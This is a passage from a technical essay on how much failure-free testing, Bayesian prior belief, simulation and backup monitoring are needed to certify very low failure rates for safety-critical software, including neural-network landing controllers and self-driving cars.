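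An assessor who starts with no prior knowledge needs 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing to support a median of 10⁹ hours to the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini find that an assessor who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million-hour median before testing begins.

### The least favorable prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution π(p). Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state only one or two beliefs, then uses the prior that gives the lowest posterior confidence among all those consistent with these beliefs.

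Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the landing controller never fails, so that p = 0, and has no view about the remaining 1 − θ. Placing the remainder at or below ε would count in the controller's favor. Placing it far above ε would also help, because such a controller would probably have failed during the test. The least favorable place is just above ε, which gives

Pr( p ≤ ε | N passes ) = θ ÷ ( θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^N )

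Setting this to 1 − β and solving for N gives

N ≈ (1/ε) × ln( (1 − θ)(1 − β) ÷ (θβ) )

With θ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the logarithm is 0.75, so a target of 10⁻⁶ takes 750,000 landings instead of three million.

| Prior belief that p = 0 | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1/ε | 6.8/ε |
| 50% | 2.9/ε | 4.6/ε |
| 80% | 1.6/ε | 3.2/ε |
| 90% | 0.75/ε | 2.4/ε |
| 95% | 0 | 1.7/ε |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

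At 95% confidence, a prior belief below about 49% requires more runs than plain counting does. With a prior belief of 95%, the formula requires no runs, so the certificate rests entirely on the prior.

A bad controller passes the shorter test much more easily. Suppose that of 1,000 controllers, 900 are perfect and 100 have a p just above ε. After 0.75/ε runs each, all the perfect ones and about 47 of the bad ones have passed, so bad controllers make up 5% of those that passed, as intended. If only half had been perfect, the figure would be 32%. The Bayesian test therefore depends on a justified belief that 90% are perfect, while plain counting limits the chance of passing a bad controller to 5% whatever the assessor believes.

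Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. They put the rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe takes 275 million fatality-free miles if those miles are the only evidence. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

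A strong prior belief in safety makes a failure more damaging to certification. In the landing example, a single failure proves that p is not zero. All the remaining belief then lies just above ε, so no number of further passes can certify the controller. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tire or engine may fail. Even so, after one fatality, establishing a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ takes 3.9 billion miles with the 90% belief, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

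Zhao and colleagues also warn that the least favorable prior for one question can be optimistic for another. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, work out the least favorable prior for predicting future operation. If an assessor gives a car's safety system a 50% chance of being free of faults, and a fleet then runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another failure-free year is at least 80%. That chance is over 95% if the assessor starts with a 90% belief, but only 50% if the assessor starts from ignorance. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that these worst-case predictions approach the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

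### Grounds for believing in perfection

Confidence that a system has no dangerous faults is useful because it limits the chance of failure however long the system is used. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If its software fails with probability 10⁻⁷ per flight, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure. If there is a 90% chance that the software has no dangerous faults, the chance of a failure is at most 10%, however many flights there are. Strigini and Povyakalo add that this confidence is not enough by itself, because a faulty version might fail on 1% of flights. Testing is still needed to limit the harm if the software is faulty, but the required bound on the failure probability is far looser than 10⁻⁹.

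Bertolino and Strigini consider a belief above 90% plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a claim about specific failures that a formal proof rules out. A neural network that lands an aircraft from camera images is not simple, and proofs about neural controllers, such as Bak and Tran's for ACAS Xu, cover only part of the controllers' behavior.

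An assessor could also base prior belief on the record of earlier products. If n products from the same development process all met their requirement, and the assessor started from ignorance about the process, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But the assessor has to know that all eight succeeded, and there is no accepted measure of whether a new product is similar enough to count as the ninth. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) addresses the first difficulty by using the earlier systems' failure-free operation as evidence, instead of assuming that they were perfect.

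A more basic objection applies to trained networks. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao write that the software of self-driving cars "cannot be expected to be fault-free" because it relies on imperfect machine learning, so they set a lower limit on p that is above zero.

Strigini and Povyakalo reply that near-perfection is almost as useful. Nobody can be certain that a past product had no faults, but after close scrutiny and long operation, assessors can be fairly confident that its p is zero or very near it. In the landing example, if the 90% belief is only that p is at most g, where g is less than ε, the required number of runs is 0.75/(ε − g). This is 0.83/ε if g is a tenth of ε and 1.5/ε if g is half of ε. If g equals ε, testing adds no confidence.

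This answers the mathematical part of the objection but leaves open what evidence could support the belief. A tester relying only on counting runs would need 23 million clean landings to be 90% confident that p is below 10⁻⁷, almost eight times the three million that the belief was supposed to reduce. The belief is therefore useful only if it is based on something other than counting runs.

Zhao and colleagues look for prior evidence outside the network. Self-driving cars often have a separate safety system with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. On an aircraft, a monitor could abandon the landing approach whenever the aircraft leaves a fixed corridor. The assessor then needs to believe that the monitor is correct and that its intervention always prevents the accident. The second is harder to justify close to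 the ground, where there may be no time to climb away.

### Evidence from a fleet

Fleet records can strengthen a prior only if they match the intended use. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticizes methods, including conservative Bayesian inference, that assign the same failure probability to every mile. Popov's model gives each set of conditions, such as quiet motorways or city streets in the rain, its own failure probability and treats how often each set occurs as uncertain. In constructed examples, the model's prediction after accident-free driving can be more pessimistic than the prior if the records show that difficult conditions are more common than the assessor had assumed.

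The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data conservatively. Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer starts with limited operation and expands in stages, using each safe period to support a prediction about the next.

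### After a failure and a repair

If a run fails and engineers repair the fault, they could repeat the original test on the repaired software as if it were new. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient because it ignores the early failure. Under their first rule, the number of further runs required is the total that would be enough with one failure, minus the runs already completed. For the reactor software, that total is 6,635 demands.

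The second rule requires a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, rather than 99% confidence in a bound on p. With no failures this also takes 4,602 demands, but with one failure it takes 9,229. The total roughly doubles because, under a uniform prior, the expected value of p after N runs is 1/(N + 2) with no failures and 2/(N + 2) with one.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands, first rule | Further clean demands, second rule |
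|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, because a failure always makes the next test longer than the first one.

Both rules assume that the repair does not increase p. They don't count removing the fault as an improvement, since that fault may have caused only a tiny part of p. But Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could introduce a worse fault, a case their model does not cover. The assumption is easier to defend for a fix to a few lines of code than for retraining, which can change every weight in a network and create failures in conditions where the old version passed.

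### Old runs and a retrained network

Zhao and colleagues allow for this by asking how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Call this probability φ, and let θ be the belief that the old version never fails. After M clean runs of the old version and N of the new one, the lowest posterior probability that the new version meets the target is

A ÷ ( A + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^(M+N) + (1 − φ)(1 − ε)^N ), where A = θ + φ − 1

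The middle term in the denominator represents the case where both versions have a p just above ε. The last term represents the case where the old version never fails and the new one has a p just above ε. Failure-free runs of the old version shrink the middle term but not the last.

The table gives the clean landings needed with the new network for a target of 10⁻⁶ at 95%, with θ = 0.9.

| Belief that the new network is no worse | After 750,000 clean old landings | After unlimited clean old landings |
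|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 0 |
| 95% | 780,000 | 110,000 |
| 90% | 1.3 million | 870,000 |
| 80% | 1.9 million | 1.7 million |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. After 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version, the new one needs about 19 million if φ is 99% and 170 million if it is 80%, which is more than the 69 million the old version needed from the start. This happens because the assessor had a strong direct belief in the old version but knows the new one only through an uncertain comparison. An extremely long fatality-free record for the old version can even raise the number of miles the new one needs, because the record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

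*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% sure that the failure probability per traffic scenario is at most 10⁻⁴ in each season. For a bound of 10⁻³ on that probability, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add little. The paper lists retraining as another change that makes old evidence uncertain, but leaves changes to the system itself to future work. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines the operating record from before a change with prior confidence that the system has no faults.

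For a retrained network, φ is the hardest number to justify. Zhao and colleagues point out that a history of improving versions does not show that the latest update is an improvement, and a forecast based on the trend gives no warning until the next failure. As possible evidence, they suggest simulator tests before release and libraries of regression tests, which repeat earlier cases on the new version. If the simulator is fast enough to run three million new landings, repeating the whole test is simpler than defending a value of φ. Reusing old evidence is more valuable for real flights and road miles, which take years to collect again.

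## When the required number of runs is out of reach

Certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by counting alone takes about three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying continuously would need 342,000 years to collect them. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 60 million hours in its lifetime, so collecting them would take fifty such fleets. Simulation makes some counts of this size feasible, but the simulator must then be accurate enough to support the claim.

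### What simulation costs

The total computing time depends mostly on how long one processor core takes to run one episode. The table shows how long 10,000 cores take to finish 3/ε episodes.

| Target ε per episode | One second each | One minute each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 days | 7 months | 34 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 9.5 years | 570 years | 34,000 years |

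If a core costs five cents an hour to rent, three billion episodes cost about $42,000 at one second each and $150 million at one hour each.

A developer who can spend a month on 10,000 cores has 8.6 seconds of computing for each episode at a target of 10⁻⁹, so each core must simulate the 120-second landing at about 14 times real speed. Simple models stay within this limit. All the runs would take two hours at the 0.025 seconds per run of Xu and colleagues' simulated car, and ten days at the three seconds of Devonport and Arcak's leg brace. Camera input makes the limit much harder to meet. The landing network processes 1,200 images per episode, which leaves about 7 milliseconds to render each one, run the network on it and update the flight dynamics. The developer must also repeat all the runs for every retrained version.

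### Can anyone measure a rate of 10⁻⁹?

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish failure rates this low. Their example is a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure.

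| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant computer because they were so expensive.

They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers find and repair faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. At ten inputs a second, meeting the mission target requires a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged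 from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

In simulation, ten thousand copies running at a hundred times real speed would cut the 114 years to 14 months. Butler and Finelli expected little from faster testing, since flight control software usually takes up most of its computer's capacity and checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Both points are weaker for the landing controller, because a tester can run the network on faster hardware than the aircraft carries, and the simulator can check with almost no computation whether the aircraft left the runway.

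Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is practical in some cases. At a British defence laboratory, he built an automatic test setup for a control algorithm already in service. The setup ran 320 test cases per second on each core and spent most of that time checking the answers. The algorithm alone could handle about a million cases per second. At 320 tests per second, the 4.61 million tests needed for a target of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence take four hours on one core.

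Ashmore has little confidence in the exact result, but he thinks even an estimate within a factor of ten would improve decisions. Suppose an accident happens if one mechanical part fails, which has probability 10⁻⁵, or if software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻². Engineers who assign the software an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, will spend their effort on the first part. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, and it fails independently of its backup, the two together cause an accident with probability 10⁻⁴ and are the more urgent problem.

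The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ashmore's four-hour figure applies to software that answers one request at a time. For real-time software, where the claim is about failures per hour, the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours instead of 4.61 million tests, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". The landing controller falls between the two cases because a landing has a fixed end but lasts two minutes.

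### Miles on public roads

Cars have a looser target and larger fleets, so they are a good test of how far real operation can go. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to support three claims at 95% confidence. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues use the same death rate.

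| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at most that of human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the car has an 80% chance of passing. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish the cars' safety by test driving before selling them.

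The conclusion depends on the size of the fleet. One message in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those would be customers' cars, so the public would take the risk before the evidence was available.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the smallest of the three figures for deaths. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09 deaths.

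Those miles cannot be treated as failure-free, because Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together and its figures imply about three crashes in this combined category. If all three were fatal, the upper bound would be 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo considers the distance too short for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes. There is plenty of data on injury crashes, and Waymo's cars have 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

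A tester also has to decide in advance which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August, after the period covered by these data. According to police, another car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo includes crashes in its statistics regardless of fault. If the test used the same rule, a death like this would count, and a single death raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles.

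Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends Kalra and Paddock's reasoning but notes that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's system and its use have both changed. The company combines miles from many software releases, so its rates describe the fleet's history and may not match the current version. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because it has driven few miles on freeways. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets were weak evidence about freeway construction zones, where repeated incidents led the company to suspend driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

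### How accurate the simulator has to be

A simulator can supply the missing billions of runs, but they only bound the failure probability of the simulated system. Let p_sim be that probability and p_real the one in operation. Then

p_real ≤ p_sim + d

where d is the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions of trajectories. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Failure is one such event, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than d.

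To certify 10⁻⁹ this way, the tester also has to show that d is below 10⁻⁹. If the simulator leaves out a fault that crashes the real aircraft once in a billion landings, that fault alone adds 10⁻⁹ to d, and the tester would need billions of real landings to notice it. Simulator errors can also add up over a trajectory. If the simulator's distribution for each step is off by up to δ, d can approach 1,200δ for a 1,200-step landing, so the tester would have to keep δ below about 10⁻¹².

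Small errors in a disturbance model can make the simulated failure probability very different from the real one. Suppose a landing fails when a single Gaussian gust exceeds some limit, and the simulator uses too small a standard deviation for the gust. The table shows the real failure probability that corresponds to each of two simulated values.

| Real spread compared with simulated | p_sim = 10⁻⁶ | p_sim = 10⁻⁹ |
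|---|---|---|
| 1% larger | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5% larger | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% larger | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% larger | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

A 10% error makes a 10⁻⁹ failure 25 times as common but a 10⁻⁶ failure only about eight times as common, because the rarer failure lies further out in the tail.

In the 10% case, the total variation distance is about 0.046, so the formula guarantees only that p_real is below 4.6%, almost two million times the actual value. The bound is this loose because it must hold even if the whole difference between the two distributions consists of failures, whereas most of the difference here is in ordinary gusts.

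A tester who knows that gusts are Gaussian can do much better by measuring their standard deviation. If p_sim is 10⁻⁹, being 95% confident that p_real is at most twice that requires knowing the standard deviation to within 1.9%, which takes about 3,600 independent measurements. As with margins, though, these measurements provide little evidence about whether the Gaussian model still holds six standard deviations out, where the failures occur.

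The distance d can be useless when the simulator gets the flight dynamics wrong. Suppose the simulated aircraft is slightly too light, and only the starting state is random. Every simulated path may then differ a little from every real one, which makes d equal to 1 even if almost all landings end the same way. Robustness margins handle this better because they allow small differences between paths.

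### Adding a few real runs

The most direct way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to repeat each real flight in the simulator, with the same starting state and the recorded wind. Let q be the chance that the real aircraft fails while the simulated one passes. Then p_real is at most p_sim + q. If 100 paired flights produce no such disagreement, the 95% upper bound on q is about 3%. Reducing that bound to 10⁻⁹ takes three billion real flights, so pairing saves no real flights when the tester compares only passes and failures.

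Comparing margins gives more information per flight. For any allowance a,

p_real ≤ Pr( simulated margin < a ) + Pr( real margin falls short of simulated by a or more )

Billions of simulated runs can bound the first term. For the second, suppose a is one meter, and in 100 real flights the difference between the two margins averages zero with a standard deviation of 15 centimeters. If the differences are Gaussian, the second term, the probability of a one-meter shortfall, is about 10⁻¹¹. But 100 flights leave the standard deviation uncertain, and at its 95% upper limit of 17 centimeters the probability rises to 2 × 10⁻⁹, twice the target. Without the Gaussian assumption, the second term is again about 3%. A physical argument that the difference can never exceed one meter, of the kind Cleaveland and colleagues' method needs, would remove the term.

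Real runs are more informative when the tester concentrates them on rare, dangerous conditions whose frequency is known from other records. If gusts above a certain strength affect one landing in 10,000, then 300 real landings in such gusts without a failure show that at most 1% of them fail, so strong gusts contribute at most 10⁻⁶ to p_real. Testers cannot produce such gusts on demand for a real aircraft, though road testers can come closer to choosing their conditions by adding simulated traffic to a real car's surroundings, as Feng and colleagues did. The failure rate for the other 9,999 landings in 10,000 must still be estimated in the simulator.

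Developers can also take the conditions from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system in simulation. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These tests are good evidence about situations in which people crash, but they can't reveal situations that people handle easily and the network does not.

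### Sharing the target with a backup

If no single component can meet 10⁻⁹, engineers can add a backup, such as the monitor described earlier, which makes the aircraft abandon the approach and climb away. The probability of an accident is

Pr( controller fails ) × Pr( backup fails, given that the controller has failed )

If the first factor is 10⁻⁴ and the second is 10⁻⁵, their product is 10⁻⁹. By the 3/N rule, the first requires about 30,000 failure-free landings and the second about 300,000 successful interventions, not counting the extra runs needed because β is split between them. This appears to reduce the total from three billion runs to 330,000.

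The condition "given that the controller has failed" makes this difficult, because the tester needs 300,000 landings in which it has failed, and it fails in only one of every 10,000. Producing them by plain simulation takes 300,000 × 10,000 landings, which is three billion again.

Testing the backup on ordinary landings takes far fewer runs but measures the wrong probability. Suppose the controller and the backup both use cameras, and 1% of the controller's failures happen because a low sun blinds both. The backup then fails in at least 1% of the cases where the aircraft needs it, and the accident probability is at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target. Averaged over all landings, this glare adds only 10⁻⁶ to the backup's failure probability, so the backup could easily pass a test for 10⁻⁵ on ordinary landings.

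The backup also takes over in unusual states, such as when the aircraft is banked and 30 meters to one side, so tests that all start from a stable approach don't cover those cases.

Restarting the backup many times from each saved controller failure may add little evidence. Three million simulated landings produce about 300 failures, and restarting the backup 1,000 times from each, with fresh gusts, gives 300,000 tests. But if the cause of the original failure decides whether the backup works, these tests provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The bound on the probability that the backup fails after the controller does is then 1%, and the bound on the accident probability is 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling or splitting can produce more distinct failures from fewer runs, provided the method reaches all the important ways the controller fails.

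### Why independence needs evidence

A shortcut would be to multiply the failure rates of the controller and its backup, which assumes that the backup is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed. Engineers often make this assumption for hardware, but Butler and Finelli considered it unjustified for software, because programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people may reason wrongly about the same thing.

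Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If two versions with that failure rate failed independently, they would fail together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were far more common than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

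Neural networks can also fail together because they share training data. If engineers train a controller and its backup on the same recordings, and few of those show landings in low sun, both networks may well perform badly on such landings, even if their designs differ.

When failure rates are very low, a test with no joint failures is only weak evidence that the versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they instead fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. Testing therefore cannot confirm independence for systems in which joint failures should almost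 never happen, although it can refute independence when they are common.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, loosening the requirement or giving up on measuring such rates by experiment, and liked neither. A simple backup makes the problem smaller because engineers can then check part of it without sampling. Ashmore proposes testing a monitor on every input that should make it act, if there are only a few million such inputs. Sometimes a tester can cover every possible input. For example, a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals has 134 million inputs, and a 32-core computer would test them all in under four hours at Ashmore's testing speed.

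If the monitor keeps no memory between inputs, such a test shows whether its program ever gives the wrong command, whatever the controller has done. The test does not cover a wrong sensor reading, or a correct command to climb that comes too late for the aircraft to obey. Ashmore adds that a safety argument must also consider what happens when the monitor acts unnecessarily. If it abandons one good landing in a hundred, the risk from the extra climbs and second approaches also counts against the target.
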